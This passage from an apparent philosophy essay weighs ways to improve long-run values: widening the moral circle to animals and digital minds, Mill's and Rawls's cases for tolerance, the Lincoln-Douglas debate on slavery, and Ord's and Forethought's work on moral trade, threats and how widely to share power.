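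Finally, fixing a value can be better when rivals are about to entrench the opposite one. In 1861 the Confederate states adopted a constitution that forbade their congress to pass any law impairing the right to own slaves. Opponents of slavery could not have kept the question open by declining to fix their own position, because the Confederacy was entrenching the opposite one.

A ban on slavery also protects reflection. Enslaved people could not vote, publish or argue with their owners on equal terms, and several southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. Any public reflection on slavery while it continued left out the people who knew most about it, so protecting reflection and fixing particular values conflict less here than they do for most values. It is easier to justify fixing a rule that lets more people take part in later judgment than a doctrine about what they should conclude.

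People can wrongly believe that all of these conditions hold. The men who wrote the Confederate constitution were sure they were right, thought abolition was a terrible wrong, distrusted the judgment of future majorities, and feared that their opponents would act first. They did not consult the roughly three and a half million people enslaved in their states.

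## Widening the circle of moral concern

A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter for their own sake. The men who wrote the Confederate constitution could ignore three and a half million enslaved people because they gave those people's interests hardly any weight. Anyone who campaigns for a wider circle has already answered one of the questions that reflection is supposed to settle. Even so, many people who want to improve values for the long run think that widening the circle, especially to animals, is as safe a bet as protecting reflection.

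### From a historical pattern to a strategy

*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) traces the modern image of the circle to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, who used it in 1869. Lecky wanted to explain why people in different ages judged the same practice, such as gladiators killing each other for sport, so differently. He thought their standards varied but moved in one direction, with concern covering first the family, then a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Peter Singer made the image famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he proposed that reasoning drives the expansion. People began by helping their relatives, but once they defend their conduct with reasons, they find it hard to explain why only their relatives should count.

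Anthis and Paez propose expanding the moral circle as a strategy. By their definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since an earlier time if and only if the community now gives more moral consideration to a number of entities that it gave less than full consideration at the earlier time. The definition doesn't specify which entities deserve more consideration, so people can agree that a circle has expanded and still think the expansion was a mistake. It also doesn't account for losses. If a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two other groups of 100 each, its circle has expanded by this definition, although 800 fewer individuals now receive concern.

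Their moral argument for widening the circle needs only two claims. The first is that all sentient beings, meaning those capable of good and bad experiences, matter at least to some extent. We have reason to consider how our choices affect others for better or worse, and our choices can affect any being that can suffer or enjoy itself. The second is that people now disregard many of these beings, such as most animals. The argument doesn't require utilitarianism, and someone who thinks a human counts for far more than a hen can accept it.

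The argument about the far future takes more steps:

1. The future may contain vastly more sentient beings than the present, including artificial ones very unlike us.
2. People have often treated powerless and unfamiliar beings terribly when they gained by it, as they do on factory farms.
3. Groups already inside the circle will probably stay there, but the circle may stop growing before it takes in every sentient being.
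4. Concern for one excluded group makes concern for the next more likely.
5. Widening the circle now therefore lowers the chance of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The forum post *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* makes a similar argument. It separates risks to the number of future beings from risks to the quality of their lives. The case for working on quality does not depend on the view that more beings would be better.

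The fourth step is the weakest. Anthis and Paez point out that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's main society for the prevention of cruelty to animals. They cite psychological studies finding that people who draw a sharp line between humans and animals show more racial prejudice. But a generous temperament or growing wealth could explain both findings. Anthis and Paez reply that the slave trade was still highly profitable when Parliament abolished it. That is a good answer for abolition, but it does not show whether abolition later made people kinder to animals.

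### The argument from uncertainty

We can have a reason to include a being without being certain that it matters. If it might matter, and including it costs little, we risk a large loss by leaving it out and only a small one by letting it in. Let p be our credence that the being matters, H the harm that inclusion would prevent if it does, and C the cost of inclusion, which we pay either way. Inclusion is better on average when

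p × H > C

Suppose a country is considering two policies on farmed fish (the figures here are invented). Requiring farms to stun fish before killing them would cost people 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if fish matter. Closing the farms would cost 120 and prevent 300.

| | Fish matter (credence 0.30) | Fish do not matter (credence 0.70) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require stunning | +95 | −5 | +25 |
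| Close the farms | +180 | −120 | −30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stunning rule is worth adopting if the country's credence that fish matter is above 5%, but closing the farms is worthwhile only if it is above 40%. If fish don't matter, the country loses 5 units by adopting the rule or 120 by closing the farms. It can regard the smaller loss as modest insurance.

Effort that goes into widening the circle of moral concern could have gone to something else, which is why the foundation leader in an earlier section was right to buy malaria nets instead of paying for campaigns against cages.

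The argument is simplest when we are unsure about a fact, such as whether fish feel pain. If we are unsure whether an animal's pain counts morally, the answer also depends on how we compare the view that it does with the view that it doesn't, and normalising the two views to the same range would weaken the case for including animals.

Anthis and Paez also think we should expect mistakes of exclusion to be worse than mistakes of inclusion, because people have wrongly denied concern far more often than they have wrongly granted it. That comparison relies on present opinion about which cases were mistakes. If our ancestors wasted enormous effort on beings that did not exist, we tend to call it superstition and not count it as a mistake of inclusion.

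### How wide is the circle now?

Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. According to the figures they cite, about 87% of American adults believe that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans. Yet around 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999.

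*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduces a scale that measures how much moral concern a person has and how far it reaches. Participants place each of 30 entities in an inner circle of beings they feel personally obliged to protect (3 points), in an outer circle (2), on the fringes of concern (1) or outside the moral boundary (0). The entities come from ten groups of three, including family and friends, foreigners, villains, intelligent animals, simpler animals, plants and the natural environment. Total scores range from 0 to 90.

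Among 117 Americans in the first study, the average score was 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by the participants' own group, people they revered, stigmatised people and outsiders. Intelligent animals came next, then the environment, simpler animals and plants, and finally villains. Scores were not significantly related to age, sex, religiosity or political conservatism.

Scores on the scale also predicted some self-sacrificing choices. In one study, Crimston and colleagues asked people to imagine a dictator who would wipe out a group, such as prisoners, chimpanzees or coral reefs, unless someone volunteered to die in its place. People with higher scores were more willing to volunteer, even after the researchers controlled for 17 other characteristics, including empathy and religiosity. The effect was small, and hardly anyone can know what they would really do in that situation.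 Another of the six studies found that scores were linked to actual volunteering.

People with very different moral views can get the same total. Someone who puts the villains and everything nonhuman outside the boundary, and everyone else in the inner circle, scores 45 and would do nothing for a hen. Someone who puts half of the 30 entities in the outer circle and half on the fringes also scores 45, but would do a little for almost anything. The averages also varied across three American samples from the same recruitment site, at 44, 54 and 45, a gap much too large to be chance. The scale is better for comparing people within one study than for measuring how wide a society's circle is.

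The size of people's moral circles seems to depend on social conditions as well as argument. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), a comparison of 36 countries, found smaller circles where people trusted each other less and where they saw more economic inequality or thought society was breaking down. If these conditions cause the difference, a wider circle may shrink in a crisis.

Americans report more concern for farmed animals than their diets suggest. According to Sentient Media, a 2023 survey by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) found that 79% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about how industrial farms affect animal welfare, and that 75% favoured a ban on new factory farms. In ASPCA's *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*, 78.4% of people under 30 were concerned about animals raised for food, compared with 66.7% of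 older people. This difference could mean that concern is growing, or only that people become less concerned as they age. A survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that favours widening the circle and with which Anthis is affiliated, found no significant change in opposition to animal farming between 2017 and 2021.

Voters may be more willing to support regulation than to change what they buy. Faunalytics' *Political Animals* tested how candidates would fare with eight proposals on food and farming. Only candidates who promised stronger regulation to reduce the number of animals on factory farms did better than those who proposed no change. They could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, and 55% among conservatives.

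Artificial intelligence is a newer case. In 2021, 48.25% of Americans in a survey by the Sentience Institute agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, and 74.91% that they deserve respect. Both questions were about AIs that are sentient by assumption. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked 1,099 Americans in late 2024 whether any sentient AI exists, and 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were unsure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. A second sample, from the recruitment site Prolific, showed less concern for AIs, and 57% supported a ban, so the results depend partly on whom researchers ask.

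Support for a ban is hard to interpret, because some people may want to protect AIs from suffering while others fear what sentient AIs might do to us. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people tend to regard AIs as more capable of doing wrong than of being wronged, and they show more concern when researchers emphasise an AI's likeness to humans. Likeness is a poor guide to sentience, so people could feel concern for a chatbot because of its humanlike manner and none for a system that really suffered but did not resemble us.

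### Has the circle also narrowed?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that moral concern seems to have steadily expanded only if we ignore those who have lost it. Ancient Greeks consulted gods on state business and spent heavily to honour them, but almost every supernatural being has since dropped out of moral concern, and so have the dead. Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul for ever, and provided for ten chaplains. The college now has one chaplain and prays for him twice a year. Gwern also counts prisoners among the excluded, citing an estimate that at least 50,000 American men are in solitary confinement on any day. Societies have repeatedly changed their minds about abortion, and if a fetus matters as much as a child, the millions of abortions each year would cancel centuries of apparent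 progress.

Some of these changes concern facts rather than values. C. S. Lewis remarked that nobody becomes more humane by giving up mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house. Likewise, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because she no longer believes in him has not become callous. Gwern quotes Lewis's remark, but complains that defenders of the expanding circle use this reasoning to avoid counting any loss of concern as a narrowing. He seems right that they apply it unevenly, since they count concern for fish as an expansion even when it comes from a new factual belief, that fish feel pain.

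Whether factory farming has narrowed the moral circle is also disputed. *The moral circle is not a circle*, a reply to Gwern, argues that it probably did not do so in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside the circle. Anthis and Paez think that the circle implied by people's choices has clearly narrowed, now that factory farms hold over 100 billion animals. They disagree about whether treating a being worse shows that people care less about it, or only that new technology lets equally indifferent people harm more animals.

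Narrowing is a serious objection to the claim that history is bound to include everyone, though Anthis and Paez do not make that claim and list ancestors and supernatural beings among the losses. Narrowing also shows that the argument from uncertainty covers more than animals. The dead might have interests in how we treat their wishes, and honouring a will is often easy, so anyone who accepts the argument for fish should probably take the wishes of the dead more seriously too. The unborn might matter, but protecting them places a heavy burden on pregnant women, so whether p × H > C holds depends on a person's credence. A god might exist and be owed infinite honour, in which case any credence at all outweighs every burden. Averaging faces the same problem of fanaticism, and advocates of a wider circle also need some limit on tiny credences.

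### More beings, for better or worse

People who care about a kind of being may want more of them to exist. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) notes that we are already widening the circle in practice by creating new beings who have, or might have, moral standing. Total utilitarians welcome additional beings whose lives are good. Suffering-focused views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, can imply that the same growth is a disaster.

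Egg farming shows how the two can differ. Suppose a caged hen has 5 units of suffering and 3 of enjoyment, and a cage-free hen has 2 of suffering and 3 of enjoyment. A successful campaign against cages might raise prices, so that farmers keep fewer hens. It might also make people feel less guilty about eating eggs, so that they eat many more.

| Outcome | Hens (millions) | Suffering (million units) | Enjoyment minus suffering (million units) |
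|---|---|---|---|
| Cages | 100 | 500 | −200 |
| No cages, fewer hens | 80 | 160 | +80 |
| No cages, many more hens | 300 | 600 | +300 |

The reform widens the moral circle by the same amount whether farmers keep fewer hens or keep 300 million. If they keep fewer, it is an improvement on both the total view and a view that counts only suffering. If they keep 300 million, it is the best of the three outcomes on the total view and the worst on the view that counts only suffering.

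The disagreement matters more if the future is larger. Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, imagines a civilisation of 10^30 beings who each live for a hundred years and accept one day of the worst possible suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. This permits more than 10^28 years of such suffering in total, although the limit sounds strict.

Anthis and Paez pose a similar choice, whether to create a world that has a 99% chance of containing only wonderful lives and a 1% chance of containing only lives much worse than any human has endured. If the suffering in the bad case is as intense as the happiness in the good one, and a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, creating the world is worth 0.99 − 0.01w, which is positive only if w is below 99. Someone who gives some credence to very high values of w may therefore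 want to refuse, even if she thinks w is probably 1.

### Wild animals

Anthis and Paez estimate that there are about a trillion wild birds and mammals and perhaps more than a quintillion (10^18) insects and other small creatures. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of these die early from hunger, disease or predation. Several philosophers therefore think that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, though nobody knows how to measure what a newly hatched fish experiences.

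Including wild animals in the circle does not settle what we should do for them. Most people who care about wild animals want to protect their habitats, which keeps the populations large. If most wild lives are miserable, habitat protection makes things worse on both total and suffering-focused views, but if most are good, it makes things better on the total view. Philosophers such as Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka regard wild animals as sovereign communities that we should generally not interfere with. A few philosophers have proposed redesigning nature to reduce suffering, which would horrify many people who value species and ecosystems for their own sake.

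Anthis and Paez reply that even if people decide to leave nature alone, they will decide better if they have considered the animals' interests. This is reasonable if people get the facts right before they act on a large scale. Someone can care about animals and still be quite wrong about what is good for them. Such mistakes matter less in the long run if later generations can correct them, and much more if people take wild ecosystems to other planets before the mistakes are corrected.

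### When concern backfires

Baumann worries that advocates of animal rights may end up defending wilderness, which is one example of how widening the moral circle could increase suffering. Vinding thinks there is a small but significant chance that a narrower circle would lead to less suffering. People who do not care about digital minds may have less reason to create them in enormous numbers, but they would also have less reason to avoid making them suffer for profit, which is the danger Anthis and Paez have in mind.

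Vinding still expects widening the circle to do good on average. He recommends combining it with a deeper concern for suffering, because people who care about more beings may still permit terrible lives. Deeper concern alone may also leave out most beings. The combination is clearly safer for his aim of reducing extreme suffering, but a total utilitarian could regret it, because people whose main concern is suffering might choose to forgo a large and mostly happy population.

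Wider concern can also take resources from people. Anthis and Paez describe a community that shares its wealth among individuals with a certain trait, then decides that the trait is irrelevant and shares with a much larger group. If its original view was correct, it has wronged the original members by leaving them much worse off. Anthis and Paez reply that a community should widen its circle only when this maximises expected choiceworthiness, and that it is then not to blame if it turns out to be mistaken. This excuses the community, but the original members are still much worse off.

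Even if we give each small creature very little moral weight, their combined interests may outweigh those of all humans. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that insects matter and that, if they do, each counts for a millionth of a human. With 10^18 insects, their expected weight equals that of 10^10 humans, which is more than the 8 billion alive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find this difficulty in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, which endorse general principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests but recommend fairly conservative policies.

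One response is to separate a duty not to harm from a duty to help. Anthis and Paez say that sentience gives us strong reasons not to inflict serious harm, which is much less demanding than a duty to improve the lives of a quintillion insects. But farming kills vast numbers of insects, so even the duty not to harm could be demanding. Another response is to deny that many tiny claims add up to a large one. Total utilitarians think they do, so the problem remains for anyone who gives their view much credence.

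### Would it happen anyway?

If reflection would eventually lead people to include all sentient beings, a campaign can only bring the date forward. Suppose a campaign ends factory farming in 2100 instead of 2150. With 100 billion animals on factory farms at any time, this would prevent 5 trillion animal-years of factory farming, an enormous benefit but a tiny one compared with what could happen over millions of years. A commenter under *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* notes that inevitability can make the work look both easier and less important.

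Anthis and Paez answer that timing could still have permanent effects. If values lock in between 2100 and 2150, the lasting values will include animals only if the change comes at the earlier date. If the chance of lock-in during those years is 10%, the campaign has up to a 10% chance of changing the whole future after them, and almost all of its long-run value comes from that chance.

Suppose instead that reflection would not lead people to include animals. An opponent can then ask why the campaigner trusts her own view over the one that careful people would reach. She can fairly answer that everyone taking part in the reflection would be human and most would profit from the old practice. Appointing someone to speak for the animals would make the reflection fairer. This assumes that the animals' interests might count, which is a much weaker assumption than that they count equally.

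### Which kinds of widening are the safest bets?

The table shows roughly how five policies fare on four views, setting aside unforeseen effects.

| Policy | Only people matter | Total wellbeing of all sentient beings | Suffering comes first | Species and ecosystems matter in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the cruellest treatment of animals that people already keep | small loss | gain | gain, unless numbers rise a lot | about neutral |
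| Study which beings can suffer | small loss | gain | gain | about neutral |
| Create many more happy animals or digital minds | loss | gain | loss | loss if they displace nature |
| Protect wild habitats for the animals' sake | depends on cost | depends on how wild lives go | loss if wild lives are mostly bad | gain |
| Redesign nature to reduce suffering | large cost | gain if it works | gain if it works | great loss |

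None of these policies is positive on all four views, as change R was on its original scores, so moral circle expansion is not a safe bet. Bans on cruelty come close, because any losses are small. They also require little agreement about what makes a life good, since hardly anyone who thinks hens matter would defend a cage in which a hen cannot spread her wings. Research on sentience has even smaller losses, and it improves the estimate of p, on which every other policy depends.

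People can repeal a ban on cages, but once a billion digital minds exist, people can only kill them or leave them to live as they are. So it is safer to widen concern before creating new kinds of beings. The ban on sentient AI that two-thirds of Americans supported in 2024 would postpone the decision about whether to create such minds. If the ban became permanent, a total utilitarian could count the happy minds that never existed as an immense loss. MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire after 20 years unless legislators renew them. A ban with that rule would lose far less by the total utilitarian's measure, and would still prevent a large population of suffering minds from arising before anyone knew how to recognise their suffering.

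## Tolerance, pluralism and moral trade

Each of those policies on animals and digital minds depends on a disputed answer about who matters or what is good for them. It may be safer to encourage values about how to live with people who disagree. These include putting up with some practices one thinks wrong (tolerance), letting several ways of life exist side by side (pluralism), and looking for deals with opponents (moral trade). People can accept all of these however they think hens should be treated. But someone who is certain that a practice is a grave wrong may regard tolerating it as complicity.

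### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave the classic argument for tolerating opinions. People who silence an opinion believe it is false, but they might be wrong, and they are deciding the question for everyone else without letting them hear the other side. People in every age have held opinions that later generations found absurd. Mill added that a man who was an Anglican because he was born in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had been born in Peking.

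Mill considered the objection that governments act on fallible judgment whenever they levy a tax or go to war, so they may also suppress a doctrine they believe to be harmful. He replied that there is a great difference between believing an opinion because everyone was free to refute it and nobody has, and assuming it is true in order to stop anyone refuting it. In his view, we may act on our opinions, but we are entitled to be confident in them only if others are free to criticise them.

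Suppose our credence in a doctrine is 0.70, and a generation of open debate would discredit it with probability 0.60 if it is false and 0.10 if it is true (these figures are invented). If the doctrine survives the debate, our credence should rise to 0.84. If the law forbids criticism, the doctrine survives whether or not it is true, so our credence should stay at 0.70.

Mill argued that the usefulness of a doctrine is as open to dispute as its truth. He was answering people who would protect a doctrine from criticism because it is useful, even if they are not certain it is true. His point also applies to anyone who promotes a value for its long-run effects.

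The argument protects speech better than conduct, because debating slavery harms nobody, but continuing it during the debate harms the enslaved.

### Agreement for different reasons

Mill also defended liberty by appealing to an ideal of individuality, which a monk who values obedience has little reason to accept. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) therefore treated Mill's liberalism as another rival doctrine and looked for principles that people with different doctrines could share.

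Rawls started from what he called the fact of pluralism. In free societies, people will always hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, and only oppressive state power could make everyone keep to one. So he proposed principles of justice that cover only a society's main political and economic institutions and let individuals decide the purpose of life. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposed doctrines accept such principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Protestant might support freedom of conscience believing that God wants sincere faith, and a utilitarian might support it because persecution causes misery.

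Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides. Suppose two churches of equal strength tolerate each other because neither could win a war. If one of them grows to 70% of the population, it loses its reason for restraint. Tolerance based on an overlapping consensus should therefore last longer than tolerance based on a balance of power.

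Rawls accepted that an overlapping consensus is sometimes impossible until people's firmly held beliefs change. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that his theory cannot give modern democracies the stability he hoped for. One difficulty concerns believers who think false worship damns souls. Under his theory, they must put shared political principles ahead of saving their neighbours, and it is hard to give them a reason to do so without taking sides about religion.

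### Making errors easier to find

Diversity may also help a society discover its mistakes. According to the blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but later generations may recognise a few as advances, as they did with those of the first abolitionists.

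Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that most of the benefit of honest disagreement comes from increasing the number of people who share power from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who will champion a rare view containing an insight that everyone else has missed. If one person in 10,000 would do so, a ruling group of 100 has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The estimate depends heavily on that guess of one in 10,000.

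Finding an error does not guarantee that people will correct it. By 1858 about half of the American states had abolished slavery or never allowed it, and the other half were defending it more fiercely than before.

### Douglas, Lincoln and the right to do wrong

In 1858 Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, was defending his seat against Abraham Lincoln. In their last debate, the *Seventh Joint Debate*, they argued over whether the new western territories should be free to allow slavery. Douglas wanted the people of each state and territory to decide for themselves. He said the country would have peace if they all minded their own business.

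He applied the principle even when it did not favour slavery. He had opposed a proslavery constitution for Kansas because only a small minority supported it, and the voters of Kansas then rejected it by nearly ten to one. He also argued that if the founders had insisted on one rule for the whole country, twelve slaveholding states would have outvoted the single free one and imposed slavery on all of them permanently. Local choice, he said, had since allowed the free states to become the majority. This was a serious argument, because when most people are wrong, local differences let the better view survive in some places.

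Douglas had also said that he did not care whether a territory voted slavery "up" or "down". Lincoln answered that this was logical if slavery was not wrong, but if it was, nobody could claim "a right to do wrong".

Lincoln wanted to keep slavery out of the territories, so that the public could believe it was on its way to extinction. He did not demand immediate abolition. He denied that the federal government had any power to disturb slavery in the states where it existed, and said he did not seek full social and political equality between the races. So he too was willing to put up with slavery for a time, but he refused to treat it as a matter of local taste.

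The difference between restraint and indifference matters to anyone who wants to spread tolerance. People who refrain from using force against a practice can still argue that it is wrong and may persuade others to end it, while people who have learned not to care have no reason to try. Lincoln feared that Douglas was teaching the public to regard Black people as nothing but property.

Fornieri and Tuck recount in *Lincoln-Douglas Debates* that Lincoln won the popular vote but lost the Senate election, because state legislatures chose senators at the time and Democrats controlled the Illinois legislature. Douglas had predicted that the country could remain half slave and half free forever, and Lincoln disagreed. The Civil War began within three years.

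Douglas's plan also gave no say to the people it affected most, those enslaved in the territories, because he held that white men had founded the government for white men. A better principle would leave a choice to those who make it only when the people it harms have a say in it. That principle rules out slavery, but it is not neutral between moral views, because we still have to decide who counts. A vegetarian thinks that eating meat harms a being that has no say, and an opponent of abortion thinks the same about ending a pregnancy. Each will view tolerating the practice much as Lincoln viewed letting territories choose slavery.

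### Tolerating the intolerant

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper described the "paradox of tolerance". If a society tolerates the intolerant without limit, they may destroy it, and tolerance with it. People on both the left and the right now cite the note to justify banning speech they consider hateful.

Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, objects that Popper regarded suppression as a last resort. Popper thought suppression most unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep intolerant movements in check. He claimed a right to use force because such movements might forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols". On this reading, Popper is close to Mill, because he would suppress a movement because its members stop other people from arguing, not because its doctrine is false.

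Mounk would punish violence and threats but not offensive opinions. He points out that fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage were deeply immoral, and that opinion changed even though the law let people keep expressing those views. He adds that the people who decide what to censor are nearly always the powerful.

His evidence comes mainly from democracies that survived, so it is a weaker guide to how often tolerance fails. Popper's note is broader in one place than Mounk's reading, because Popper writes there that any movement preaching intolerance should count as outside the law. An intolerant movement could also win an election without violence and then silence its critics by statute. Entrenched rules like Germany's guard against this without punishing anyone's opinions.

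### A trade between two friends

Tolerance may only mean that people leave each other alone, and they can sometimes do better by making a deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade made possible by the parties' different moral views.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but eats meat because he thinks animals do not matter morally. Each is frustrated that the other will not make what looks like a small sacrifice. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities, up from about $100 a year. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

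The invented figures in the table show why both regard this as a gain. Each column includes the person's own inconvenience or expense and the good that person thinks the change does.

| Change | Value to Victoria | Value to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Paul stops eating meat | +10 | −1 |
| Victoria gives more to fight poverty | −3 | +5 |
| Whole deal | +7 | +4 |

Neither would make their change without the other's. Nobody has to compare a unit in Victoria's column with one in Paul's, so moral trade avoids the problem that made averaging across theories difficult. It resembles the imagined bargaining inside one undecided person's mind, except that the parties are real people who can refuse.

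People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two campaign gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side, so each should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. Such deals can help rival advocates escape a prisoner's dilemma in which they spend their money undoing each other's work.

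When no simple deal is better for both sides, a coin toss can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two people with different projects can each do 5 units of good by working alone. If they work together, the one whose project they choose counts the result as 12 and the other counts it as 4. Whoever has to join the other's project would refuse, because 4 is less than 5. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each expects 8. Ord notes that one of them could instead compensate the other, for example by redirecting a donation.

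### Two kinds of trust

Victoria has to trust that Paul really gives up meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends can ask each other, and strangers can show receipts or deposit money that they lose if they break the deal. Regular checks also help, because they give both sides a reason to keep the arrangement going. Without checks, someone who thinks promise-breaking is always wrong is a safer partner than most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and would have to break a promise if doing so secretly did more good.

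Victoria also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is trust that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. This is the issue of contingency again. If c is the probability that Paul gives up meat only because of the deal, then with the figures in the table the deal is worth 10c − 3 to her, so she should refuse if c is below 0.3. Paul may not know what he would have done, and a contract cannot establish it. The problem is smallest for short deals between people who trust each other to guess honestly.

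The prospect of payment can also tempt people to behave badly. Someone who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the gains from trade but not make trade harmful overall, because people who saw that their offers made things worse would stop making them.

Organised moral trade was tried during the American presidential election of 2000, when websites helped supporters of Al Gore in safe states swap votes with supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states. The Gore votes were then cast where they might change the result, and the Nader votes still counted towards the 5% his party needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later upheld such swaps. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to pair equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed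 before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

A moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord thinks that if people of all views take part, the trades are unlikely to make things worse overall. But not everyone with something at stake can take part. At Alton, Lincoln said that the founders could not have got their Constitution unless they had permitted slavery to continue. Opponents of slavery accepted the compromise for the sake of union, and slaveholders accepted it because they kept their slaves. Both sides gained by their own standards, but the compromise harmed the enslaved, who had no say in it.

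### Sharing the galaxies

In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what moral trade could achieve if humanity settled space. They think moral trade is a more realistic route to a near-best future than convergence on the right view, because only some people would have to reach that view, provided they could trade with the rest.

Their main example involves a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a small group of total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while the utilitarians took all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine. This works because a single galaxy nearly satisfies the majority's view, so the majority loses little by giving up the others, while the utilitarians think each additional galaxy adds as much value as the last.

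Groups could also trade because they care about different places, some want resources sooner, or some are more willing to gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to find such deals with little effort and to make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust, but they still could not show what someone would have done without the deal.

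Trade is harder when both groups always want more. They may still find a "hybrid good", which serves both views at once. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half of all resources and could achieve 50% of its ideal on its own. If they pooled their resources to create a hybrid society that was 90% as good as the ideal by both standards, each group would achieve 90%. If the hybrid were only 40% as good, they would do better to use their resources separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good hybrids to be rare, because the ideal on each view is likely to be very specific.

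People with similar views may have less to trade than people with very different views. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each make deals with Claudia, but no act of worship serves both their gods.

### Threats

One group can also exploit another's values. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Bob is then worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Threats are dangerous even if people rarely carry them out, because a little deliberate harm can outweigh a lot of good. Suppose 99% of resources produce good and the other 1% produce harm that counts a hundred times as much per unit of resources. The total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

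The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of whether trade would bring about a near-best future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| If the correct view holds that | Nobody carries out threats | A small share of resources goes into carrying out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and harms do not count much more than goods | likely | likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and harms count far more or cannot be offset by goods | likely | unlikely, and the result could be worse than nothing |
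| Value keeps growing with resources | unlikely unless other groups' aims happen to fit | unlikely, especially if harms count far more |

They conclude that preventing threats is very valuable even if it requires sacrifices. They also admit that they have not studied threats closely and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. People with the right values may be the least willing to make threats, and so the most likely to lose their resources to those who do.

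### How widely to share power

Trade can help the right view only if somebody with power holds it. Forethought's essay on moral diversity describes a hypothetical auction of space resources. Most bidders want only nearby galaxies, so the distant ones go cheaply to two small groups, committed altruists with the right values and rivals whose plans are incompatible with theirs. The value of the future is the altruists' share of what the two groups buy. The essay assumes that altruists and rivals each make up one in 10,000 powerful people. The last column of the table also assumes that one powerful person in a million would destroy everything and could do so alone.

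| People sharing power | Expected value, nobody destructive | Expected value, one in a million destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

The essay combines several such models and puts the best number of rulers at between 10,000 and a million, though its author suspects that the true figure is higher. The author thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, and leaves out the injustice of seizing power. The models also assume that powerful people differ as much as two people picked at random, but members of a group that seized power would probably be much more alike. The exact figures don't deserve much trust, but the difference between a handful of rulers and many thousands is so large that it would remain even if the assumptions were considerably wrong.

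### Goods that everyone values a little

Two groups that combine their aims in a hybrid good can at most double what each achieves. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor describe how moral trade to fund moral public goods could achieve far more. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries.

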